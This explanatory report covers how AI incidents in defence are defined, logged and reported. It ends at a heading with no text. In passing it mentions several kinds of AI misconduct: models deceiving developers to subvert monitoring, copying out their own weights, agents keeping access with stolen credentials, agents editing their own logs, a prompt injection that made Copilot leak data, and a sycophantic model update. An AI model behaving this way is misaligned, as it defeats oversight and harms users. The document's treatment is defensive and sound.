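# Recording, analysing and rehearsing AI incidents in national security

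## What counts as an AI incident in national security

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system contributes to harm. Some definitions also include events that could have caused harm but did not. In national security, the term covers failures of AI systems that defence and intelligence bodies use, such as software that recommends targets, sorts surveillance images or forecasts demand for spare parts. It also covers incidents in which AI from outside government becomes a security matter. For example, a criminal group might use a commercial model to break into a power company, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by operating software tools on its own) might stray into a government network while its developer is testing it.

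Who owns an AI system affects how a government can respond to an incident. An army can switch off its own targeting software, question the operator and pull the records. When a company owns the system, the company controls the software, staff and records, so the government has to ask for access and may first learn of the incident from the press.

Suppose an army uses an image classifier to find rocket launchers in drone footage, and the classifier labels an ambulance as a launcher. If the army fires on the ambulance, that is an incident. If an analyst checks the footage and calls off the strike, it is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or because someone or something stopped it. If a tester had found earlier that a ladder on the roof was enough to fool the classifier, that would be an AI vulnerability, a weakness that someone could exploit or that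 could cause failure, whether or not it has yet done so. None of these cases is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it, because the analyst can ignore the classifier. An example of loss of control would be an agent that uses stolen credentials to keep operating after its operators revoke its access.

People define and record AI incidents to learn from them. Operators and software record what happened, investigators use the record to work out why, and the system's owner changes the software, the training or the procedure. Officials then rehearse the next failure in an exercise, and if the players need a log that nobody keeps, the recording has to change too. Airlines and hospitals work similarly, but in national security, secrecy, adversaries and combat make it harder to learn from incidents. A unit that classifies its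 failure cannot freely warn another unit that runs the same software. An adversary may have caused the fault and would want to read the report on it. Combat destroys equipment and the logs on it, leaves little time for paperwork, and makes harm harder to define, because a weapon that works as intended injures people.

### Five definitions

As of July 2025, there was no consensus definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), and lawmakers have since added more definitions. Of the five that matter most here, three come from civilian policy and two from bills on the US military.

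The usual starting point is the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, built on a comparison of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. Their "AI incident" is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

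- (a) injury or other harm to the health of one or more people;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure, in its management and operation;
- (c) human rights violations, or breaches of legal duties that safeguard fundamental rights, labour rights or intellectual property;
- (d) "harm to property, communities or the environment".

The four categories cover more than their wording suggests. Financial loss counts as harm to property, disinformation falls under (c), and "use" includes deliberate misuse. However, the harm must have actually occurred. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a short guide to the definitions, uses the separate term "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident, and Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards.

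The EU AI Act defines only a "serious incident". This is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to (a) death or serious harm to a person's health, (b) serious and irreversible disruption to the management or operation of critical infrastructure, (c) infringement of duties in EU law that protect fundamental rights, or (d) serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the wording of the civilian definitions and found that this one, like the OECD's, is based on harm that has already occurred. *Article 73* of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but the Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

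California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most capable general-purpose ("frontier") models, uses the term "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues reproduce its four limbs:

- (1) Someone accesses, modifies or copies out a frontier model's weights without authority, and death or bodily injury results. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model.
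- (2) A catastrophic risk (in the statute, one of mass casualties or very large property damage) materialises and does harm.
- (3) Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- (4) The model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation that sets out to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

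New York has since adopted the same definition.

The first of the two military texts is section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the print of May 2026. It would create a programme for incidents that arise from AI systems within the Department of Defense. A "covered AI incident" is an event in which an AI system does one of the following:

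- (A) causes operational, safety or security harm that was unintended;
- (B) "operates outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails";
- (C) materially degrades mission performance or reliability, whether in the real world or in an "operationally representative environment";
- (D) operates in a way that "could have resulted in significant unintended operational, safety, or security harm" under reasonably foreseeable circumstances.

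A companion term, "covered AI vulnerability", includes exploitable weaknesses and systemic issues that could materially affect a mission, compromise a system's integrity, create a safety risk or lead to unauthorised or unintended behaviour.

The other is the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4656, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June. Its "covered incident" is any of seven things:

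- (A) theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, including a model's own attempts to copy them out, and credible evidence of attempts or of material vulnerabilities;
- (B) attempts by a foreign adversary to reach or influence sensitive information, systems or intellectual property related to AI, for instance through insiders;
- (C) a compromise of the supply chain behind a model that could reasonably affect what the Department receives;
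- (D) poisoning of, or tampering with, training data, system prompts, safety filters, monitoring systems and the like;
- (E) discovery of a material vulnerability, backdoor or failure of access controls;
- (F) "materially concerning model behavior" that nobody had previously disclosed to the Department, with deception, new cyber-offence capability and "unauthorized autonomous action" among the examples;
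- (G) any other incident for which the Secretary of Defense finds timely notice necessary.

Neither bill had become law by the start of December 2026. The House passed H.R. 8800, which included the AI incident programme, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, the Senate had voted against opening debate on its own version. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed negotiation and passage among the tasks ahead. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers trying to attach chip-export rules to the bill at the end of the month. The final wording could therefore differ from the May print, or Congress might not pass a bill at all.

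### Four cases

The table applies the five texts to four hypothetical cases. The entries are interpretations of the wording, and those in the EU column disregard the Act's military exemption.

| Case | OECD: AI incident | EU AI Act: serious incident | California SB 53: critical safety incident | H.R. 8800: covered AI incident | S. 4656: covered incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A targeting aid names a wrong target and the operator rejects it | No; a hazard | No | No | Yes under (D), if significant harm was foreseeable | Only if the fault is materially concerning and new to the Department (F) |
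| A logistics model slowly gets worse | Once it causes a listed harm, such as financial loss | Only if the harm reaches the Act's thresholds | No | Yes under (C), once the decline is material | Not unless tampering caused it (D) |
| A company's agent enters a government portal during a test | Only if a listed harm follows; otherwise a hazard at most | Only if a listed harm follows, such as a breach of fundamental-rights duties | Only if it also deceived its developer as (4) describes, or did harm under (2) or (3) | Only if the system is within the Department's programme | Yes under (F), if materially concerning and undisclosed |
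| A foreign service steals model weights | Doubtful: no AI system's use or malfunction caused the loss | Doubtful, for the same reason | Only if death or injury results (1) | No, though the weakness behind it may be a covered vulnerability | Yes under (A) |

The civilian definitions clearly cover almost none of the four cases. H.R. 8800 covers the targeting aid and the logistics model, and S. 4656 covers the stray agent and the stolen weights.

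The rejected target is the clearest example of why the treatment of near misses matters. Under the OECD's terms it is a hazard, so a duty that applies only to "incidents" does not cover it. The EU defines a serious incident but has no matching category for near misses. Limb (D) of H.R. 8800 covers near misses, but only if the possible harm was significant and the circumstances that would have produced it were reasonably foreseeable. Limb (A) has neither condition, so a small harm counts as an incident only if it happened. For the targeting aid, the test is whether a tired operator, or one with ten seconds to decide, would foreseeably have accepted the target. That seems the right test, because the rejection is evidence about the operator, and the software will still name the same wrong target next time.

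Much of the military wording does not require harm. A surveillance tool that runs a search outside its legal approval meets limb (B) of H.R. 8800 even if nobody is worse off. S. 4656 does not make harm a general condition for a covered incident, and it counts attempts and newly discovered backdoors in full. The Senate bill therefore treats such vulnerabilities as incidents, while the House text keeps the two separate. If a supplier finds and closes a backdoor in one of the Department's systems before anyone uses it, that is a "covered incident" under the Senate bill but a "covered AI vulnerability" under the House bill. Anyone who combines figures collected under the two bills will need to account for this difference.

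A definition that requires realised harm works badly for stolen model weights. The damage may come years after the theft, when a foreign intelligence service uses the model, and investigators may never connect the two. The first limb of California's definition nevertheless requires death or bodily injury. Limb (4) does cover one kind of event without realised harm, deception of the developer, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that such a clause determines whether anyone has to report an event before harm occurs. But its conditions are tight. It would not cover an agent that entered a government portal because someone misconfigured the test network, since the agent deceived nobody. On the other hand, the exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception, so a developer who was testing the agent's programming skill could not rely on it.

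The texts also define harm differently. The OECD's list of harms comes from civilian life, so a drone's failure to spot an enemy column counts as harm only if someone can trace an injury to it. H.R. 8800 covers such failures by including "operational" harm and "mission performance". It also contains the word "unintended", which the OECD's definition lacks. Read literally, the OECD's wording covers a lawful strike that goes to plan if the use of an AI system led to injury. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide which incidents to address, so a defence ministry could exclude such strikes, but it would have to do so itself. The word "unintended" also excludes the harm an officer causes by deliberately misusing a targeting aid, so that case has to qualify under limb (B), as a breach of legal guardrails.

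The logistics model's forecasts might be 5 per cent out in January, 6 per cent in March and 9 per cent in June, with no single day on which the incident occurred. The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows for such a gradual decline, and Perset and Aranda add that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. H.R. 8800 refers to "an event" that "materially degrades" performance but does not define "materially". Somebody in the Department would have to set a threshold for each system, or units will report the same decline at different points, if they report it at all.

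### Wide or narrow

The argument for a wide definition is that it gives early warning, since a near miss can reveal a fault before anyone has died. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries use near-miss surveillance to detect trouble, that AI has no widely adopted equivalent, and that this may keep people from spotting hazardous conditions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also includes near misses in its working definition, for consistency with safety science, but cautions that the definition may not be ready to use as it stands. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system.

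A broad definition of an incident also encourages people to report what automated monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Cloud services are very different from a command post, but the operator who rejects a wrong target is often the only one who knows it was wrong. If she believes an incident must involve a casualty, she will not record it.

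The European Commission says one aim of the Article 73 duty is to detect risks early. This aim fits poorly with a definition that requires death, serious damage or a breach of rights, because reports can then warn of further cases only after the first serious harm has occurred.

The case for a narrow definition is that a broad one produces too many reports. If a classifier labels 20,000 objects a day and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, and every error an analyst catches counts as a near miss, that system alone can generate up to 200 reports a day, and the one that matters will be hard to find. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same problem in automated monitoring, where people have to triage and validate large numbers of alerts. A definition also determines legal obligations and liabilities. A company that faces penalties for a missed report will either send everything, with its lawyers' caveats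 attached, or argue over every word, and in both cases the receiving office learns less from each report.

Neither side has much direct evidence. The argument for recording near misses relies largely on evidence from other industries, because no near-miss system for AI is widely used. The argument about volume is partly arithmetic and partly a guess about how people will behave. But the two sides are mostly discussing different thresholds, since an organisation can record many events and still send only a few upward. The OECD's vocabulary allows for this, with grades that run from hazard and serious hazard to incident, serious incident and disaster. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, similarly proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, with standard components to keep the data consistent. For a defence ministry's internal programme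 that protects people who report in good faith, the wide definition looks better, since an unnecessary report takes up an analyst's time but a missing one may do much more harm. Drafters have more reason to keep the list of reportable events short where a private company can be fined for missing a report.

### One fault, many deployments

Even a perfect definition would not settle how to count incidents. Suppose 40 units run the same image classifier, and in one week it mistakes an ambulance for a rocket launcher in every unit. In two of the units, someone fires. A clerk could defensibly record this as one fault, 40 events, or two incidents and 38 near misses. Sidhu and colleagues list several of these counting questions among the field's open problems, including when an incident begins and ends, whether recurrences of one failure count once or many times, and how to count harm that one model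 causes across many people or separate deployments.

The figures mean different things depending on whether they count events or faults. If the army extends the classifier from forty units to four hundred, the count of events may rise tenfold although the software is no worse than before. A count of faults doesn't reflect the scale of harm, since it stays at one whether two people died or two hundred. H.R. 8800 would have the Department tell Congress each year how many reports it received. That number also depends on how diligently units report, because a conscientious unit files more reports than a careless one with the same equipment.

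A sensible register would probably hold one entry for each fault, a linked entry for each occurrence, and the number of deployments, so that readers could work out a rate. The House text's two terms could support this, with "vulnerability" for the fault and "incident" for each occurrence, but section 1501 contains no instruction to link them. Linking events also requires knowing that they share a cause, which nobody knows when they are first reported. Units may have adapted the model to their own data or connected it to different sensors, so it takes investigation to establish whether they have the same fault. Classification can also keep their reports in separate systems, where no analyst sees them together.

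A fault with only one recorded near miss may be the most dangerous entry in the register. If forty units use the same classifier, they share its weaknesses, and an enemy who discovers one can exploit it against all of them at the same time.

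## What has to be logged before anything goes wrong

If two units report that the same image classifier mistook an ambulance for a rocket launcher, an investigator needs to find out whether one fault explains both reports. That requires the footage that each unit's copy of the classifier processed, along with that copy's software version and settings. This information belongs in an activity log, a time-stamped record of an AI system's inputs, outputs and actions, including its use of tools. Without a log, investigators can rarely reconstruct the failure.

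### Why running it again is not enough

The obvious way to investigate a wrong answer is to ask the system the same question again. With AI agents this rarely reproduces the original run, according to *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on testing them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain why. An agent works in rounds, and each round starts from a state: the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved material, the available tools, and the condition of outside things such as files and databases. Software turns part of this state into text for the model, which is the model's context. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), draws one, and repeats. Hydari and Iqbal write the output of round *r* as

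$$Y_r = D_\lambda(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S_r), R_r)$$

where *S* is the state, *P* gives the token probabilities of a model with weights *θ*, *D* is the method of drawing a token, with settings *λ*, and *R* is the state of the random-number generator. Anyone who fixes all of these, along with the numerical behaviour of the hardware, gets the same output every time. But a change in any of them can change a token, and one changed token can lead to a different search, a different document and a different conclusion.

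Investigators rarely control all these terms. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may replace a model with a new version under the same name without telling users. Even when the version stays the same, the provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the rounding in the calculation enough to change a token. The database that the agent searched has also changed since the incident.

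Engineers can remove the rounding differences, but this reduces throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small open model, but lost about 61.5 per cent of throughput. Reproducing last week's output would still require a copy of any database the system used, as it was then.

Rare errors are also hard to reproduce. If a tool gets a location wrong once in 200 runs, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 20 new runs will all get it right. It takes about 600 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once.

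The alternative is to replay the run from a record. *NovaFabric* (2026) separates re-execution, which sends recorded inputs to a live model, from reconstruction, which works from stored evidence. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a design in which the software answers each repeated request with the stored response instead of calling the model. *Chronicle* used this approach on six recorded failures and reproduced each one identically in 20 repetitions. A developer can then change one component, hold the rest fixed and check whether the change prevents the failure. Six failures is a small test, but the method is sound as long as the software stored the responses during the original run.

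### The record, field by field

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the fullest account of what to keep. It sorts the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools, and distinguishes what belongs in an incident report from what developers and deployers should keep for investigators. For example, a report can contain a redacted log while the developer keeps the complete one and provides it on request.

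**Model and version.** An incident report should name the exact model and system version, so that investigators can group incidents with the same origin. Developers should keep a change log for each version, covering training data, feedback, learning methods and the scaffolding, which is the code that assembles the model's inputs and runs its tools. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made a model excessively flattering. The company said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause this. Nobody can test such an explanation without a list of the changes. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), a presentation from a US defence-funded software institute, proposes setting up a database of AI systems before any incident occurs, so that a report can link to a system's history.

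**System prompt and settings.** The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model. In May 2025, a change to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator without the prompt might have blamed the training data. Ezell and colleagues also recommend including non-sensitive settings in the report, such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens.

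**Inputs and retrieved data** include the user's request and everything the system fetched. In the EchoLeak case, researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose private information. Ezell and colleagues note that the public advisories omit evidence that would explain why the assistant complied, including the email itself and the intermediate prompts.

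Developers should store the outputs of every component, including filters, as well as the final answer. They should also store the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates while working towards an answer. A trace can contain an explicit false assumption, but it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer, so investigators should treat it only as a lead.

**Tool calls.** The log should record the tool and its version, the arguments, the response and any error for each call. Ezell and colleagues would also record the tool's state before, during and after the call, because an agent's own log may not show what someone set up in an earlier session.

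The record should show whose authority the system used. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log contains a confirmation for one email with an attachment, but the server that issues permissions has no matching grant. The log establishes that someone confirmed something in the chat window under a user's account, but not that anyone authorised sending that attachment to that recipient.

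Message histories and approvals record part of what the operator saw and decided. A command post also needs to log what was on the screen, how long it was there, and whether the operator opened the source. Otherwise an investigator cannot tell whether the operator showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts, or whether the screen hid that evidence.

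**Clock time.** Every entry needs a time from a common reference, because the components may run on different machines whose clocks disagree.

Agents that remember, delegate and work in groups need further fields. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew up a list for security incidents from the input of 23 experts. It adds:

- every read from and write to the agent's memory, since an attacker may have planted a false entry weeks earlier;
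- the autonomy that the design allowed and the autonomy that the agent actually exercised;
- the chain of delegation back to the person or agent that started the task, with the identity behind each tool call;
- the messages between agents, and which agents in fact took part.

The last item matters because components that each work as expected can still cause an incident when they interact. The experts, who co-wrote the paper, call the scheme preliminary. It is their informed judgement about what investigators will want, and nobody has yet tested it on a set of real investigations.

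How long to keep the logs is a separate decision. Ezell and colleagues reported that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. They recommend a similar default that developers can extend for an investigation, with longer periods for high-risk uses even if no one has reported an incident. The EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. Pustozerova and colleagues object that a slow compromise may take longer than that to surface, and that the Act does not specify log fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. The Act exempts military uses, so defence ministries would have to set their own rules anyway.

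### A ten-line log

Suppose a headquarters uses an AI tool to summarise overnight intelligence reports. One morning the tool's summary lists a rocket launcher in the wrong village, and the summary goes to the artillery cell. The tool, the places and the log below are invented.

| Line | Time | Entry | Question it answers | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 05:00:00 | Model build 3.2 starts; installed two days ago | Which model wrote the summary? | Whether the recent update introduced the fault |
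| 2 | 05:00:00 | System prompt 14 ("give one grid reference per sighting"); temperature 0.7; seed 8812 | Which instructions and settings applied? | Whether the instructions ruled out an answer with two possible locations |
| 3 | 05:12:07 | Analyst 27 requests launcher sightings in Sector 4 | What did the analyst ask for? | Whether she had specified the sector |
| 4 | 05:12:09 | Tool retrieves report R-118, version 2: "launcher at Karsa, 02:40" | What did the model read? | Whether the source was already wrong |
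| 5 | 05:12:11 | Tool looks up "Karsa" in the place-name database, with no sector filter | What did the tool ask the database? | Whether the query was too broad |
| 6 | 05:12:12 | Database returns Karsa in Sector 9, then Karsa in Sector 4 | What came back? | Whether the database lacked the right village |
| 7 | 05:12:15 | Model writes "launcher at Karsa" with the Sector 9 grid reference | What did the model write? | Whether the model or later software introduced the error |
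| 8 | 05:12:16 | Screen displays the summary; the lookup result stays folded away | What could the analyst see? | Whether she had a fair chance to notice |
| 9 | 05:12:41 | Analyst 27 approves; no edits; R-118 not opened | Who accepted the summary, and after what checks? | Whether a person approved it at all |
| 10 | 05:12:43 | Message server delivers the summary to the artillery cell under the analyst's permission to publish | Where did it go, and on whose authority? | Who needs the correction |

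With all ten lines, an investigator can see that the source was ambiguous but not wrong, that the database returned both villages, and that the error appeared between lines 6 and 7. The investigator would then replay the run several hundred times with the two villages in the opposite order, to see whether the model just takes the first result. If line 6 is missing, the headquarters may spend months replacing a database that worked, and if lines 8 and 9 are missing, any judgement about the analyst is a guess.

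The logged times also need to be accurate. If the message server's clock ran 40 seconds slow, line 10 would read 05:12:03, and the summary would appear to have reached the artillery cell before the analyst asked for it.

### Noticing the failure

Nothing in the ten lines would set off an ordinary alarm, because every step finished quickly and without an error. Automated monitors mostly watch for slow or failed operations. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a monitor that raises an incident when more than 4 per cent of a service's calls fail within an hour.

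A study of Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024 found that people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in Microsoft's other cloud services. Monitors also raised more false alarms in generative-AI services, where 11.0 per cent of the incidents they detected were false, compared with 3.8 per cent elsewhere. Of the generative-AI incidents that people reported, 6.6 per cent were false alarms.

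Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to immaturity. Nearly half of the generative-AI services (45.9 per cent) were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many monitors from other kinds of software. Better monitors may have narrowed the gap since early 2024. But the type of failure probably explains some of the gap. In 14.5 per cent of the severe incidents they studied closely, the service ran normally but returned an invalid result, and users often spotted these cases.

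The figures come from one company and cover only detected incidents. Monitors caught the other 61.7 per cent of those incidents, so their share of all failures is unknown. An intelligence tool could have many undetected failures, since a false location may look plausible until someone visits the place.

A monitor could have caught the Karsa error with a simple rule that flags any grid reference outside the requested sector. But somebody would have had to think of the rule beforehand, and a few hundred such rules would produce a stream of alerts. Sidhu and colleagues recommend combining automated detection with human reports, merging duplicate alerts, and never letting the software suppress high-severity ones. At Microsoft, however, human reports went to the wrong team more often and took longer to resolve than those from monitors. One inexpensive improvement would be a button that attaches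 the relevant log to the operator's complaint, so that she does not have to describe the screen from memory.

### Storage, secrecy and tampering

Front-line units have limited storage and slow links, but text logs are small. If each summary generates 5 kilobytes of logs and a headquarters produces 1,000 summaries a day, a link of 256 kilobits per second can send the day's logs in under three minutes. One drone feed at 4 megabits per second produces about 43 gigabytes a day, which would take more than two weeks to send over the same link. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest recording only a version number for data that does not change, and a full copy where no version exists or the agent can write to the data. A unit could also send the text log immediately with a digest of the video, and leave the video on the vehicle for later collection. The digest is a short fingerprint that changes if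 the file does, so it cannot restore the footage if the vehicle burns. Saving only the frames in which the classifier detected something takes less storage, but it discards the evidence of every launcher the classifier missed.

On a classified network, the vendor's engineers cannot see the logs, and the people who hold them may not understand the model. Ezell and colleagues propose secure access programmes in which investigators work with the model on the developer's premises or through a special interface, with technical support. For a classified incident, it may be easier to bring the vendor's engineers inside, though this takes time and requires security clearances. The customer can instead send the vendor an unclassified imitation of the input, but the imitation may not trigger the fault. Because the network is isolated, the vendor cannot silently update the model, which helps investigators.

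When the model runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor holds most of the evidence and decides when to delete it. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered approved customers agreements under which they store no data by default. An intelligence agency might want such terms, because its questions reveal what it is looking for, but it would then have to keep the evidence itself. It can copy every request and response at its own gateway. That requires secure storage, and the copy would still not show the vendor's internal filters, any hidden reasoning or the exact build of the model. Contracts can require the vendor to preserve those records after an incident. Statutory rights to obtain logs, where they exist, serve the same purpose.

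Complete logs also contain personal data and, in intelligence work, the names of sources and targets. Replacing names with codes helps, although Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the contents of each entry and lets its owner disclose single events. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes one that makes the contents unrecoverable after a set period but keeps proof of each decision and its outcome. After that period, an investigator could still prove that the analyst approved the summary but could no longer read report R-118. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might cause an incident to force confidential details into the resulting report, which is a reason to keep the log and the report separate.

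Finally, an agent with access to its own log could alter it, either because an attacker has taken control or because someone programmed it to. The usual defence is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digest of the entry before it, so that an edit in the middle breaks every later link. This takes modest computing power. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that chaining took 93 times as long as adding entries to a plain list, yet one server core handled about 44,600 entries a second. A vehicle's computer would be slower, but a summary tool writes only a few entries a second.

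But anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite the entire chain. Detecting this requires an outside party to hold a copy of the latest digest. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about organisations, that if the operator runs the log, everyone else still has to trust the operator. If a vendor holds the log, the customer could store the digests, which are tiny and reveal nothing about the log's contents.

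A chain cannot reveal an event that the agent never recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, and Zhao and colleagues argue that auditors need a second record, made outside the agent at a point every relevant action must pass through. Auditors would then check each record against the other. In the Karsa example, the message server provides the second record by writing line 10 itself. If the tool sent a summary without approval and left it out of its own log, the server would still have a record of a delivery with no matching entry in the tool's log. This second system must also be maintained and protected, and it works only if the tool has no other way to send a message.

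## Reporting inside defence and intelligence organisations

Suppose the analyst in the Karsa example learns from a patrol at 07:30, before the artillery has fired, that the launcher was in the other village. The log holds most of what an investigator would need, but nobody will open it unless she tells someone. Line 9 also shows that she approved the summary without reading the source, so reporting the tool's mistake means revealing her own. If she keeps quiet, the tool may go on making the same mistake in every headquarters that uses it.

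A reporting system has to make it safe for staff to report problems with an AI tool and get their reports to someone with the authority to restrict it. US civil aviation gives these two jobs to different bodies, while a bill before Congress would give both to one official in the Department of Defense.

### Two models from aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington Dulles descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no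 power over them, took over the programme. It is now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the FAA still funds it.

Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), with their name and telephone number on a separate strip. Analysts read each report, may ring the reporter with questions, and then return the strip with a date stamp as proof of filing. They remove the remaining identifying details before the report enters a public database. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it, but they cannot order anyone to act. ASRS now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

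The reporter gets two protections. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, in enforcement, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Under Advisory Circular 00-46, the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the breach was inadvertent, involved no accident, crime or lack of competence, and came after five years without another violation. The pilot must also have filed the report within ten days.

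Military mishap investigators have to question people after a crash when a court martial or a lawsuit may follow. Department of Defense Instruction 6055.07 requires the armed services to keep the safety investigation separate from any legal one. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the services may not use statements made under that promise for discipline. The Air Force can make the same promise to the manufacturer's engineers. A second Air Force board then investigates for the public record and possible claims. It receives factual evidence from the safety investigation, such as flight data and maintenance records, but has to interview the witnesses again.

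This separation has survived a challenge at the Supreme Court. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), companies being sued by an injured pilot used the Freedom of Information Act to request confidential statements from the safety investigation. The Court ruled that the Air Force could withhold the statements.

ASRS handles cases like the Karsa error well. Nobody was hurt and nothing broke, so the mishap rules, which grade events by injury and cost of damage, would probably not lead to an investigation. But NASA's approach of hiding the reporter's identity is harder to copy for AI, because the log needed to explain the fault also identifies the user. The log of the Karsa run, for example, identifies Analyst 27. A defence programme would therefore have to rely less on anonymity and more on limiting what superiors can do with the reporter's identity.

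### Section 1501, step by step

Section 1501 of H.R. 8800, in the House Armed Services Committee print of May 2026, would require the Secretary of Defense to set up a Department-wide programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The programme would have to draw on established safety-reporting and vulnerability-disclosure practice and emphasise "non-punitive reporting".

The analyst could start with a protected disclosure, a report made in good faith for which nobody may punish the reporter. Members of the armed forces, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors at any tier would be able to make one. The Secretary must also require "prompt reporting" of every covered incident and vulnerability, but the section does not define "prompt" in hours or days, or specify who must report. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein,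 also finds it unclear who would have to report. The analyst, her commander and the tool's programme manager could each assume that one of the others had made the report.

Reports go to "an appropriate official" whom the Secretary designates. This official standardises the reports, looks for trends and issues guidance and alerts. The section doesn't specify the official's rank or office. Section 1512 of the same print would have the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer set up a framework for deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. If the Secretary also chose that officer to handle the reports, the office that had rushed a model into service would decide whether to restrict it. The FAA stopped running its own reporting programme because of a less serious conflict of interest.

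The official then needs the log, and the programme must include a mechanism for timely access to "relevant logs, system data, and model information". That should work when the Department holds the records. If the tool runs on a vendor's computers, however, the section gives the official no explicit power to demand the records, so access would depend on the contract.

Next, the official decides whether the report needs a Department-wide, programme-level or local response. The section contains no escalation thresholds, the agreed conditions that move an incident to a higher level of response. One wrong village in one headquarters may be more than a local matter if other headquarters run the same model build. A sensible default would be to treat any fault in a shared model as at least a programme-level matter until an investigator shows that the cause is local.

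At the two upper levels, the official coordinates whatever response the Secretary considers appropriate. The section's examples are remediation, retesting, mitigation and deployment restrictions, so at these levels the analyst's report could lead to the tool being taken out of use. The section prescribes no response for a local case.

Department-wide cases also require a documented corrective action plan and validation that its mitigation measures, "if any", are in place before operational use continues. This validation would not establish that the measures work. If the vendor adds a sector filter to the place-name lookup, a validator could confirm that the filter is there without testing whether the tool now finds the right Karsa.

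The validation rule also has no exception for units in combat. Classing a fault as Department-wide could therefore take a tool away from people who need it immediately. The official would be under pressure to call the fault programme-level instead, which requires neither a plan nor validation. A short, documented waiver for urgent operations would probably lead to more honest classification, even though it would make the rule look weaker.

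The official has no duty to tell the analyst what happened to her report, and if she hears nothing she has less reason to file another. The Secretary must, however, report to the congressional defence committees each year from 2027 to 2031, giving the number and categories of reports filed, the main trends and corrective actions, and any recommended policy changes. These annual reports must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The first could contain very little, because the section sets no date by which the programme must start.

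The programme would cover the intelligence agencies inside the Department, such as the National Security Agency, but not the CIA. Intelligence employees can already take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, but that route is for serious or flagrant problems and abuses, so it would be an odd way to report a summary tool that confuses two villages.

### Does the proposal survive?

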